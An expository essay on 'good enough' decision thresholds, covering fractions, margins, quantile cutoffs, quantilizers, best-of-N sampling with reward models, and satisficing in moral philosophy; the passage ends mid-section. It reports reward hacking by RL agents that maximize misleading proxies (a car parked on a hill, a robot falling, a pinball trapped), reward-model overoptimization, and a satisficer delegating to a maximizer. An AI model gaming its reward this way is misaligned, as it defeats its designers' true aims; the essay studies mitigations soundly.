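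A threshold set at a fraction of the best option's value requires a scale with a meaningful zero. Multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change which options pass, because the threshold grows in proportion. Adding 100 to every value, however, raises the best from 90 to 190 and a two-thirds threshold from 60 to about 127. Only the options originally worth 12 and 20 now fail, so eight pass instead of four. The addition does not change which options are better or by how much, but it raises the threshold by less than it raises each option.

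A threshold set as a fraction of the range does not depend on the scale's unit or zero, because the worst and best values change with the scale. The same is true of a fraction of the improvement, if the agent also rescales the value of its present state. Both thresholds still depend on the relative sizes of the gaps between options. Squaring the values stretches the gaps at the top of the scale, so the options worth 61 and 70 fall too far below the best one to qualify. A top-quantile cutoff needs only the order of the options and a way of counting them.

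Converting the parameter along with the values can remove some of these differences. If all values become ten times as large, an agent can raise its level from 60 to 600 or its margin from 30 to 300. It can convert a fixed level under any change to the values that keeps the options in the same order. It could also define the level without numbers, by comparison with a benchmark option, as in "at least as good as my current job".

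No such conversion works for a fraction of the best when the zero moves. After 100 is added to every value, a fraction of 160/190, or about 84%, restores the original four options. But in another choice, where the best option was originally worth 45 and the threshold was 30, the matching fraction is 130/145, or about 90%. No single new fraction reproduces the old rule in both choices, so an agent that uses fractions of the best needs the right zero from the start.

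This is easy to miss in the caption contest. Its ratings start at 1, so a caption that every voter finds unfunny scores 1, not 0. The best caption in the weaker of the two contests scored about 1.76, calculated from the percentages that Mason and colleagues report. A caption that every voter found unfunny would therefore have scored 57% of the best. To be within 20% of the best, a caption needed an average of at least 1.41. If the magazine had numbered the same answers 0, 1 and 2, the rule would have required the equivalent of 1.61 on the original scale, and fewer captions would probably have passed with the same votes.

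### Ninety per cent of maximum expected utility

The standard measure of value in decision theory has neither a natural zero nor a natural unit. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from preferences among lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains the method with three holiday destinations. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

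Her preferences determine only these relative positions. If u is a utility function for her, then a × u + b is equally correct for any positive a and any b. For example, Amsterdam and Cardiff can have utilities of 0 and 1, which gives Bangkok 0.75, or 1 and 5, which gives Bangkok 4.

Suppose someone decides to accept any option with at least 90% of the maximum expected utility, and her options are Bangkok and all lotteries between Amsterdam and Cardiff. The options she may accept depend on which of several equivalent utility scales she uses.

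| Utilities of Amsterdam and Cardiff | 90% of the maximum | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.9 | lotteries with at least a 90% chance of Cardiff |
| 1 and 5 | 4.5 | lotteries with at least an 87.5% chance of Cardiff |
| 100 and 101 | 90.9 | every option, including a certain trip to Amsterdam |
| −2 and −1 | −0.9 | nothing, not even a certain trip to Cardiff |

All four rows describe the same traveller with the same preferences. "90% of maximum expected utility" therefore has no meaning until someone chooses a zero, and the choice of zero can make the rule as lenient or as strict as one likes. A margin of 0.1 in expected utility similarly depends on the choice of unit. On the first scale, it allows her to give up a 10% chance of Cardiff, and on the second only a 2.5% chance.

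An agent can give meaning to a threshold set at a fraction of the best option's value by choosing one outcome, such as staying at home, to count as zero. If the threshold is instead a fixed margin below the best option, the agent can choose two outcomes and measure the margin relative to the difference in value between them.

The fraction of the range already uses two outcomes, and it can be stated in terms of preferences. An option passes at 90% of the range if the agent likes it at least as much as a lottery with a 90% chance of the best option available and a 10% chance of the worst. The traveller can apply this test without assigning numbers to the options, and Bangkok fails it whichever utility scale is used.

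A threshold set as a fraction of the range ignores how much is at stake. The encyclopedia notes that two people can have identical preferences over the three cities even though one finds that the options range from hellish to wonderful and the other finds them all fairly bad. The stakes can also differ between two choices made by the same agent. If its options are worth 89, 89.5 and 90, a threshold at 90% of the range is 89.9 and excludes an option only half a point below the best. If they are worth 0, 85 and 90, the threshold is 81 and an option five points below the best passes. An agent that wants to ignore trivial differences therefore needs a margin, which requires a unit of value.

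### Negative values

As in the last row of the table, the fractional rule fails whenever V* is negative and c is below 1. The threshold c × V* is then closer to zero than V*, and therefore higher, so not even the best option reaches it. If we subtract 100 points from each of the ten options in the earlier example, their values run from −88 to −10. With c = 2/3, the threshold is about −6.7, so no option passes.

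Choosing a smaller fraction, which should be more lenient, makes the problem worse. With c = 0.1, the threshold rises to −1. For the multiplicative definition, Mason and colleagues state their result on the minimum number of trials only for cases where the best average is positive.

A simple repair is to measure the permitted shortfall against the size of V* and ignore its sign:

threshold = V* − (1 − c) × |V*|

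For a best value of −10 and c = 2/3, this gives a threshold of about −13.3, so the best option passes. The rule still behaves oddly when V* is near zero. If a firm's plans range from a loss of $1 million to a profit of $3, the same c allows only plans that earn at least $2. When the best value is exactly zero, only the best option passes, whatever the fraction.

A fraction of the improvement fails in the same way when every option is worse than the present state. If a patient's health is now worth 50 and will fall to 30 at best under any treatment, half of the "improvement" of −20 gives a threshold of 40, which no treatment reaches. A fraction of the range avoids this because the best value is never below the worst. A margin also avoids it, and still works when no option is best and V* is only an upper limit that the options approach.

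### Margins over long horizons

A margin needs a stated time period as well as a unit. An agent that falls short by at most 0.01 at each of 1,000 steps can fall short by 10 in total. If the reward at each step is at most 1, that is as much as the agent could lose by earning no reward for ten steps.

The total of 10 is a reliable limit only if each step's shortfall includes the action's effects on later steps. Suppose two actions both give a reward of 1 now, but one of them also ends all future reward. Judged by immediate reward, the two are equal, so both pass with any margin. Over 1,000 steps that could each give a reward of 1, choosing the wrong action at the start loses 999.

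A margin of 10 on the whole plan is looser than a margin of 0.01 per step, because the agent can give up the full 10 in a single step. The agent can also give up more than 10 in total if it replans at every step with a new margin of 10 on what remains, since it may give up another 10 with each new plan.

Fractions accumulate differently from margins. If the steps are independent and the agent gets at least 99% of the best pay-off at each, it gets at least 99% of the best total. But an investor whose wealth is multiplied each year by 99% of the best possible growth factor has 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the best possible wealth after a century.

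*Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), by the economist Roy Radner, shows that a small margin can have a large effect over a long horizon. It considers an industry in which a few firms choose their outputs in each of a limited number of periods. The firms would earn more by jointly restricting output, but each can gain by secretly producing more. In an ordinary equilibrium, every firm makes the best possible response to the others. Radner instead assumed that each firm is satisfied with a profit within ε of what its best response would earn, and an outcome that meets this condition is called an ε-equilibrium. He found that if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which a cartel survives for any given length of time. If there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime,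 all the ε-equilibria are close to ordinary competition.

Mailath and colleagues illustrate the idea with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player loses 1. When the number of rounds is fixed and known, exact best responses lead to defection in every round. Defecting is better in the last round whatever happened before, so cooperating in the previous round brings no later benefit, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

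Suppose the game has 1,000 rounds and both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every remaining round. The most either player can gain by departing from this plan is 1, by defecting in the last round. Whether that gain falls within a margin of 0.01 depends on what the margin applies to.

- Applied to the average pay-off per round over the whole game, the margin covers it easily. The gain is 1/1,000, or 0.001, so cooperation in all 1,000 rounds is an ε-equilibrium.
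- Applied to the total pay-off, the margin does not cover a gain of 1, and neither player should settle for the plan.
- Applied at each round to the average over the rounds still to come, it covers the gain if at least 100 rounds remain, counting the current one. The players can then cooperate for 901 rounds and defect for the last 99.

Radner worked with averages, so an average margin of 0.01 per round is a total margin of 10 over 1,000 rounds. The cooperation depends on this total margin, which grows with the length of the game while ε stays the same.

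Discounting the future can have the same effect. Mailath and colleagues show this with a single player who in each period can either continue and lose nothing or stop and lose 1. Continuing for ever is best. But if the player values each period 1% less than the one before, a loss of 1 in period 459 counts as a loss of slightly less than 0.01 at the start, so a plan to stop then is within 0.01 of the best plan, judged from the start. When period 459 arrives, the player still loses a full 1 by stopping.

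Mailath and colleagues propose to measure the shortfall at the moment of the decision instead. With this definition and any margin below 1, the player never stops, and the players in the prisoner's dilemma always defect. They also prove that in any given finite game, the two measures agree for strategies without randomizing once ε is small enough. How small ε must be depends on the game's length and discount rate, so a margin that is harmless over ten periods may permit a serious loss over a thousand.

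## Top-quantile cutoffs

A top-quantile cutoff does not depend on the unit or zero of the value scale, but it needs a way to measure what share of the options lies above a given value.

### The cutoff and its base distribution

If every option counts equally, the top share q of n options consists of the best q × n of them. The general definition replaces counting with probabilities under the base distribution D:

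cutoff = the smallest number M such that options worth more than M have a total probability of at most q under D

In the ten-option example with equal weights and q = 0.4, this gives M = 55, because the four options worth more than 55 have a total probability of 0.4. A threshold of 60 has the same four options above it. The option worth 55 is on the formal cutoff but is excluded from the top share, because the four options above it already account for all of it. If q were 0.45, half of the probability of the option worth 55 would count towards the top share.

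Counting each option equally makes the cutoff depend on how someone lists the options. Suppose the list gains ten more copies of the worst option, the one worth 12. The top 40% of the 20 options now contains eight, down to the one worth 31. The agent can achieve the same outcomes as before, but its standard has dropped. If the list instead gains ten more copies of the best option, eleven of the 20 options are worth 90. That is more than 40% of the list, so the agent's standard rises to 90. Copies of existing options don't affect a fixed level, a margin or a fraction, because the best and worst values stay the same.

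Near-copies are common in practice. Suppose a traveller can take an hourly train or set off by car at any minute. If each departure time counts as a separate plan, there are 60 driving plans for every train plan.

Weighting the options can remove this dependence on the number of copies. If the eleven copies of the worst option together have a probability of one tenth, the top 40% again consists of the original four options. But someone then has to decide which options are copies of each other and how much weight each group should get.

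When options form a continuous range, they can't be counted, and even equal weighting is ambiguous. Suppose a driver must cover 60 miles at a speed between 30 and 60 miles per hour, and prefers to arrive sooner. The top 40% of options starts at 48 miles per hour if D is uniform over speeds, but at about 43 if D is uniform over travel times, which run from one to two hours.

An extreme D can make the same top-40% cutoff useless or very strict. If D puts 91% of its weight on the option worth 12 and 1% on each of the other nine, the cutoff is 12 and every option reaches it. If D puts half its weight on the option worth 90, only that option passes. We therefore learn little from "in the top 40%" until we know D and why someone chose it. D might describe how often a random search produces each option, or how often people choose each one.

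### The best of 59 random draws

When D describes a random search, an agent can find an option in the top share without knowing the cutoff. Each draw misses the top share q with probability 1 − q, so N independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − q)^N. This gives the rule:

chance that at least one draw lies in the top share q = 1 − (1 − q)^N

With 59 random draws, the chance that at least one lands in the top 5% is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95.2%, while 58 draws fall just short of 95%. The chance is the same for a thousand options as for a billion, because the formula does not include the total number of options.

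| Target | Draws for a 95% chance | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 29 | 44 |
| Top 5% | 59 | 90 |
| Top 1% | 299 | 459 |
| Top 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If the agent can rank the 59 options it has drawn, it only has to take the best one, which is in the top 5% if any of them is. The agent still does not learn where the cutoff lies, so it cannot tell which of the other 58 would also have passed.

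The guarantee concerns rank, and a high-ranking option may have little value. Suppose a safe has a million possible combinations and only one opens it. The cutoff for the top 5% is then the value of a failed attempt, so every combination meets it. Fifty-nine random attempts have about a 0.006% chance of opening the safe.

Similar reasoning about rank underlies ordinal optimization, which Ho and co-authors proposed in 1992 for designing complex systems. Accurately estimating the performance of a factory layout or a communications network may take many long simulation runs. Ordinal optimization instead uses rough estimates to find designs that rank near the top. *Universal Alignment Probability Revisited* (Lin and Ho, 2002) reports that a crude model can identify good-enough choices with high probability under fairly general conditions. It also examines how well a uniform random sample represents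 the whole search space, since a top rank within the sample is useful only if it implies a high rank in the whole space.

The 59-draw rule is less reliable when the agent has only rough estimates of each design's value. The sample still contains a top-5% design with 95% probability, but the agent may fail to pick it. In the worst case, the estimates carry no information, and the apparent best is a random draw with a 5% chance of being in the top 5%. An agent can compensate by shortlisting the designs that look best and testing them more carefully. More accurate estimates allow a shorter list, while uninformative ones would require all 59 designs to be on it to keep the 95% chance.

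Rough estimates are often good enough because an agent can learn the order of two options much faster than their exact values. Suppose two designs have true values of 61 and 70, and each simulation run has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 30. After 100 runs of each, the typical error in each average is 3, and the chance of ranking the designs wrongly is about 1.7%. Another 100 runs of each reduce the typical error only to 2.1, but the chance of a wrong ranking falls to about 0.13%.

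More runs cannot correct a simulation that leaves out something important. If the simulation ignores the risk of fire, the cheapest layout may rank first because it has no fire doors, and a larger sample is more likely to include such a layout.

### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit the harm from such omissions. Her quantilizer draws an option at random from the top share q of a base distribution D. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of her work, gives the example of an AI system that has to make money on the stock market but whose goal does not include avoiding a market crash. D might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. The quantilizer then favours actions that score well, but it seldom takes one that a human would almost never take.

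Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives an exact definition. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses option a, then:

- Q(a) = D(a)/q if V(a) is above the cutoff
- Q(a) = 0 if V(a) is below the cutoff
- an option exactly at the cutoff gets whatever probability remains

(If several options have the value at the cutoff, the agent can put them in any order and fill the share from the top.)

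With q = 0.4 and equal weights, the four best options in the ten-option example each have a probability of 0.1/0.4, or 25%. With q = 0.45, they each have about 22%, and the option worth 55 gets the remaining 11%. With q = 1, the quantilizer samples from all of D. As q approaches zero, it chooses the best option that has nonzero probability under D, which may not be the best option available.

No option is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under D. Options above the cutoff are exactly 1/q times as likely, and options below it have probability zero. The option at the cutoff fills only the part of the share q that better options leave unfilled. This part is at most D(a), the option's probability under D, because the options at or above the cutoff have a total probability of at least q under D. Dividing by q gives the option a probability of at most D(a)/q under the quantilizer.

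The limit on probabilities also limits hidden costs. Suppose each option has a cost c(a) that V leaves out, and that c(a) is never negative. Then:

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer = sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × c(a)

The last sum is the base cost, which is the expected hidden cost of drawing from D itself. If q = 0.1 and the base cost is 0.02, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 0.2. Nobody has to know which options are costly, as long as the base cost is small.

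A maximizer has no such protection. Suppose D gives one action a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that action has a hidden cost of 200. If no other action has a hidden cost, the base cost is 0.02. If this action also has the highest V, a maximizer always takes it and incurs a cost of 200. The quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so its expected cost is at most 0.2.

This example also shows that the quantilizer can reach the bound. This can happen even when harm is not rare. If 2% of the actions under D cause a harm of 1, and all of them are in the top 10%, they make up a fifth of the quantilizer's choices.

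Taylor also proved that no strategy with the same limit on hidden cost achieves a higher expected V. A strategy that makes some option more than 1/q times as likely as D does would exceed the limit if all the hidden cost came from that option. The probability of each option a therefore can't exceed D(a)/q. The quantilizer maximizes expected V under these caps by giving the best option as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

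A smaller q raises a quantilizer's average V but weakens the limit on its hidden cost, which is the base cost divided by q. The table shows the value that a quantilizer can guarantee in the ten-option example, which is its average V minus that limit.

| q | Average V | Guarantee, base cost 2 | Guarantee, base cost 10 | Guarantee, base cost 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50.9 | 48.9 | 40.9 | 10.9 |
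| 0.5 | 71.6 | 67.6 | 51.6 | −8.4 |
| 0.2 | 86 | 76 | 36 | −114 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 70 | −10 | −310 |

The best guarantee comes from q = 0.2 when the base cost is 2, from q = 0.5 when it is 10, and from plain imitation when it is 40. A designer who underestimates the base cost will therefore choose too small a q. These guarantees describe the worst case, and a quantilizer does better than its guarantee if the hidden costs come mainly from options outside the top share.

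According to MIRI, quantilization may also answer an objection to satisficing. An agent that accepts any plan above a threshold might choose to build a maximizer, since a maximizer would easily reach the threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan if D gives it a very low probability. This protection disappears if delegating to a powerful optimizer is common under D.

### When the bound fails

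The bound holds only when hidden costs are never negative. If V also leaves out benefits, large harms and large benefits can cancel out under D, making the base cost small. Suppose the best of the ten options has a hidden harm of 1,000 and the worst has a hidden benefit of 1,000. With equal weights, the expected hidden cost under D is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.4 never chooses the worst option but chooses the best one a quarter of the time, so its expected hidden cost is 250.

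Carey analyses this problem with a hidden reward, positive for a benefit and negative for a harm. The designer knows nothing about its average except that it is at least −k under D. The strategy with the best guarantee depends on how good or bad a single option's hidden reward can be.

| Limit on the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| Never above c | quantilizer | average V under Q − k/q − c × (1 − q)/q |
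| Never below −c, with no upper limit | maximizer or imitator | V* − c or average V under D − k |
| No limit in either direction | imitator | average V under D − k |

With c = 0, the first row gives Taylor's bound. Allowing for hidden benefits weakens it considerably: if q = 0.1 and k = 0.02, raising c from 0 to 1 raises the guaranteed limit on the loss from 0.2 to 9.2. In the worst case, every option outside the top 10% has a hidden benefit of 1. The quantilizer gets none of these benefits because it chooses only from the top 10%, where the options can have an average hidden harm of 9.2 without bringing the average under D below −0.02.

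When harms have a limit but benefits do not, a compromise between imitation and maximization gives a worse guarantee than the better of the two. Suppose k = 5 for the ten options and no hidden harm exceeds 20. The maximizer guarantees 90 − 20 = 70 and the imitator 50.9 − 5 = 45.9. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 guarantees only 71.6 − 20 = 51.6. All five options in its top half could have the maximum harm, while the other five have enough hidden benefit to keep the average under D at −5.

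If harms and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, any departure from D can turn out arbitrarily worse than D. Every strategy other than imitation makes at least one option more likely than it is under D and at least one less likely. If the more likely option carries a huge harm, and the less likely one a benefit that offsets it on average under D, the strategy incurs more of the harm and gets less of the benefit than D does.

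Whether hidden benefits matter in practice depends on the task. If a person's ordinary decisions have large, unpredictable good and bad effects, the average under D is a poor guide to the risk of selecting from it. MIRI notes that Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when actions under D tend to have very high or very low expected utility. They also do badly in repeated games, where many small departures from D can add up.

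The bound can also hold but be useless. Suppose every option in the top 10% scores well only because it causes a hidden harm of 50. The base cost is then at least 5, so the limit of ten times the base cost is at least 50, which allows a harm of 50 on every choice. Lowering q below 0.1 does not help, because V gives its highest scores to harmful options.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks in which the agent received a misleading reward, called the proxy. D came from human demonstrations, which Carey ranked by proxy reward. He then trained neural networks to imitate only the top share. For comparison, he trained one agent to imitate all the demonstrations and another to maximize the proxy through trial and error, using reinforcement learning.

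| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | being far to the right | reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper (a simulated robot) | 3,835 | leaning forward at the ankle | stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | score in the game | score without trapping the ball |

The maximizers earned high proxy rewards and failed at the true aim. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely. The quantilizers did better on the true measure in all three tasks.

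The comparison with imitation was less favourable. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 substantially outperformed the imitator, but larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the maximizers but true of imitation only in Hopper.

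Only Video Pinball satisfies the condition for Taylor's bound, because its hidden reward is a penalty for trapping the ball and is never positive. But quantilization did best in Hopper, where the bound did not apply. One likely reason is that people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so the demonstrations with the highest proxy rewards were also better than average by the true measure.

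A shortage of data may also have hurt the quantilizers. The top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and four for Video Pinball. A network trained on so few examples may imitate them badly, and the bound applies to the exact distribution Q, not to a network's approximation of it. The 2019 experiments used five training runs per quantilizer and small networks in two of the tasks. Their results show that quantilization can avoid some failures of maximization, but they are weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

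### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a related method that is now common with language models. The model generates N answers to a prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The base distribution is the model's own distribution of answers. The 59-draw rule is best-of-59 sampling with perfectly accurate scores.

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives the exact distribution of the rank of the best of N answers. An answer's rank u is the share of the base distribution that it outscores, so the top 5% starts at u = 0.95. The best answer has a rank of at most u only if all N answers do, which happens with probability u^N. Its average rank is N/(N + 1).

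Best-of-N has no cutoff. It can return an answer with a rank of 0.8 if the other draws are all worse, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 never returns that answer. But like a quantilizer, best-of-N limits how probable each answer can become. It can return an answer only if at least one of the N draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's probability under D. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 therefore both keep the expected hidden cost within ten times the base cost, provided hidden costs are never negative.

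| Method | Greatest increase in an answer's probability | Average rank | Chance of an answer outside the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 times | 0.95 | 0 |
| Best-of-10 | 10 times | 0.91 | 35% |
| Best-of-19 | 19 times | 0.95 | 14% |

For the same limit on hidden harm, the quantilizer selects higher-scoring answers than best-of-N. When q = 0.1, best-of-N needs 19 draws to match the quantilizer's average rank, which nearly doubles the limit. In the ten-option example with equal weights, the quantilizer always gets 90 at this q, while best-of-10 averages about 85.6.

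An agent can approximate the quantilizer by drawing 100 answers and picking at random from the ten highest-scoring. This keeps the limit at ten times and gives an average rank of about 0.946, but it takes ten times as many draws as best-of-10.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for best-of-N with any number of draws. If the reward model overrates some answers, best-of-N becomes riskier as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain one of them.

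*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses the sampling rule to prove how bad this can get. The proof uses an answer that the language model produces with a probability of at least 3/N, so by the same formula as before, N draws have a more than 95% chance of including it. In the constructed case, the average loss grows with the square root of N and is at least about 0.17 × √N times the reward model's typical error. With a typical error of 0.1 and 100 draws, the average loss is at least about 0.17. This worst case doesn't show that most reward models behave this way.

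Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring success with the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the base distribution, with ties counting as half. This is an average true rank, so it fits a method that uses only ranks. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by this measure if the reward model usually orders pairs of typical answers correctly. Too large an N can still do harm, so they propose a variant that penalizes answers the language model is unlikely to produce and whose guaranteed performance does not decline as N grows.

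Whether extra draws help depends on the largest errors. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) treats a score as the true value plus an independent error, and assumes that true values have upper and lower limits. A very high score must then contain a large error, and may not give any information about the true value.

Suppose half of the answers are good, with a true value of 1, half are bad, with a true value of 0, and each score is the true value plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a score of 5 is about 90 times as likely for a good answer as for a bad one, and this ratio keeps growing with the score. With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by a constant factor for each extra unit, the ratio stays at 2.7 for every score above 1, so at most 73% of the top answers are good. With heavy-tailed errors, an error of 100 may be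 nearly as likely as one of 99. An extreme score is then almost no evidence that an answer is good, and as N grows, best-of-N ends up no better than a single random draw. It can do worse if the errors are largest for the worst answers.

Tests with a small N may not reveal such a failure. Gui and colleagues show that if a reward model goes wrong only in the top share δ of the scores, this changes the average result of best-of-N by at most the range of true values times 1 − (1 − δ)^N, the same expression as in the sampling rule. A defect in the top 0.1% can therefore change the result by at most 6% of the range with 59 draws, but by up to 63% with 1,000.

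The evidence from real reward models is mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy with standard best-of-N first rises and then falls as N grows. With a pessimistic correction, accuracy rises consistently. Gui and colleagues found no statistically clear decline on GSM8K with up to 256 draws, probably because they used different reward models and answers. In a broader comparison of 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation.

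Gui and colleagues also produced a failure by having one reward model score answers to a harder set of mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four draws and was about six percentage points lower at 256. To detect such failures, they compare the average true value of the top-scoring fraction of answers with the average over all answers. The difference is exactly a quantilizer's average gain over a random draw. When the model was given the questions, answers in the top 1% were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. Without the questions, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would also have done worse than a random draw.

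## Arguments in ethics over the two senses of "good enough"

Moral philosophers have used satisficing to say how much good a person has to do. Their debate is about fixed and relative thresholds, not quantiles, and much of it concerns cases in which an option is good enough by one of these thresholds but not the other.

The debate starts from consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends on how good its consequences are. In the traditional, maximizing form, an act is right only if no alternative would have had better consequences. A common objection is that this demands too much. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that the affluent should keep giving until a further donation would hurt them more than it would help the recipients. Maximizing also rules out acts that go beyond duty, since it already requires the best available act. Chappell, in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount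 of Good*, adds that it is odd to call an act wrong for falling slightly short of perfection, and compares this to getting upset over a lost penny in Utopia.

In 1984, Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism, which holds that an act can be right because its consequences are good enough, even if the agent could have produced better ones. Thomas Hurka objected in 1990 that "good enough" has two meanings, and that Slote's view looks very different once we distinguish them.

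### Where the two readings agree and diverge

On the absolute-level reading, an outcome is good enough if it reaches a fixed level of goodness. On the comparative reading, it has to come reasonably close to the best result available to the agent. Hurka's *Satisficing and Substantive Values* measures closeness as a percentage of the largest improvement the agent could make, the same measure as the fraction of improvement described earlier.

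The table compares a level of 60 with a requirement to make 80% of the possible improvement. The absolute-level view here also requires the best available outcome when no outcome reaches the level.

| Situation now | Best the agent can achieve | Level of 60 requires | 80% of the improvement requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 42 |
| 70 | 90 | no improvement | 86 |

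In the first row, the situation is well below the level and the agent can raise it somewhat above, so both readings allow the agent to do less than the best. They give the same number only because of the percentage chosen. In the second row, the situation stays below the level whatever the agent does, so the absolute-level view is as demanding as maximizing. In the third row, the situation is already above the level, so the absolute-level view requires nothing more, while the comparative view still requires most of the possible improvement.

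Adopting a fixed level may not avoid Singer's conclusion. If poverty keeps the world below that level whatever one donor does, the donor must still do as much good as possible. The comparative view helps only a little. If someone could give away $50,000 and every dollar did the same amount of good, a rule requiring 80% of the most good possible would require giving $40,000. Neither threshold depends on how much the donor gives up, although the objection to Singer's conclusion was that it demands too much sacrifice.

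Hurka finds both kinds of claim in Slote's writings. An agent who may rely on either reading has to meet only the easier requirement, which is 60 in the first row, 42 in the second and no improvement in the third. The combined view is therefore the least demanding of the three. But because it permits everything that either reading permits, a counterexample to what one reading permits also counts against the combined view.

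### Hurka's test cases

Hurka thinks the absolute-level reading is attractive when the good in question is pleasure or contentment. He takes his main case from Slote. You have had a good lunch and are not hungry, though you would enjoy a chocolate bar, and one is available nearby free of charge. The argument runs as follows:

1. Taking the chocolate would make you happier.
2. If people always had to maximize pleasure, you would act wrongly by not taking it.
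3. You do not act wrongly, because you are already reasonably content.

It follows that people don't always have to maximize pleasure. Hurka says the same of a bystander who could fetch the chocolate for you. She would have to cheer you up if you were miserable, but not if you felt fine.

The argument counts against maximizing if we accept the third premise, but it supports a fixed level less than it seems to. Suppose you are at 70 and the chocolate would raise you to 71. If you refuse it, you make none of the possible improvement, so you fail Hurka's comparative test. But 70 is within a margin of 5 of the best, and more than 95% of the best. The case therefore refutes only one kind of relative threshold. To separate a fixed level from a margin, we need a case with a large benefit that requires no sacrifice, such as a wish that would raise someone from 70 to 90. A fixed level of 60 permits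 you to withhold the wish, but a margin of 5 does not. Hurka holds that nobody has to make reasonably happy people ecstatic, but this is harder to accept when the gain is large, requires no sacrifice and would go to someone else.

A maximizer can also dispute the second premise, because a free snack still takes some effort to get. *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers, 2010) describes a man, Trent, who is relaxing on a bench. To get a candy bar, he would have to give up his rest, walk to the stand and ask for one. If that trouble outweighs a minor pleasure, staying on the bench is the best option, and the case has no bearing on thresholds.

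Hurka rejects the comparative reading. If someone is in intense pain and you can relieve all of it without sacrificing anything, the comparative view permits you to relieve a reasonable percentage of it and leave the rest, which Hurka considers plainly wrong. He adds that if many people are in pain, the view would also permit you to help only some of them.

The fixed level avoids this result only if it is high enough. Suppose the pain has reduced the sufferer to 10, and full relief would bring him to 80. The 80% rule requires you to raise him to 66, but a fixed level of 60 lets you stop at 60 and leave him in more pain. Hurka can answer that nobody still in significant pain is reasonably content, so the level must be above 66 here. When there are many sufferers, we must also decide whether the level applies to each person or to the total. Tim Mulgan imagines an Achilles who can magically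 lift any number of people out of poverty but deliberately leaves some of them poor, insisting that the result is good enough. A level for total well-being could permit this, but Hurka's version does not, because it requires every person to reach the level.

A defender of the comparative view could raise the percentage, but even at 99% the view would still permit the agent to leave 1% of the pain unrelieved for no reason. Permitting shortfalls only when full relief requires a sacrifice would help more. The pain case would then not be a counterexample, since full relief requires no sacrifice in it, but closeness to the best would no longer be enough to make an act right.

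Hurka's third case is an objection to the absolute-level view. Hurka assumes that achievement is good in itself, however much people want or enjoy it, and that each of us has a duty to develop our talents. A Bach or an Einstein might reach any ordinary level of achievement with little effort. The absolute-level view then implies that he has no duty to do more, while less gifted people still have to work. Hurka finds this unacceptable, because great talent should not cancel the duty to develop it. Raising the level enough to make Bach work would put it out of most people's reach, and the view would then require them to maximize.

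One could answer that we want Bach to continue because of the music he gives other people. Hurka thinks that the duty to oneself remains when we set those benefits aside, and may even be stronger for the more talented. A defender could instead deny that this duty exists, and say that Bach would waste something valuable by stopping early but would do nothing wrong. A defender could also let the level depend on each person's talent, but a level such as "two thirds of what you could achieve" is a relative threshold. Hurka concedes that the comparative view handles this case better than the absolute one, since it still requires Bach to make an effort, but he prefers maximizing for achievement.

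Hurka also appeals to the way we talk. We tell people to be happy, not as happy as possible, whereas the Olympic motto calls for "faster, higher, stronger." Slogans are weak evidence about duties, but he claims only that intuitions on balance favour a fixed level for happiness and maximizing for achievement. If he is right, no single threshold suits every kind of good.

### Bradley's objection

Ben Bradley's objection does not depend on the kind of good. Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, formulates several versions of satisficing consequentialism and rejects them all. Two of them correspond to Hurka's readings, as Rogers restates them:

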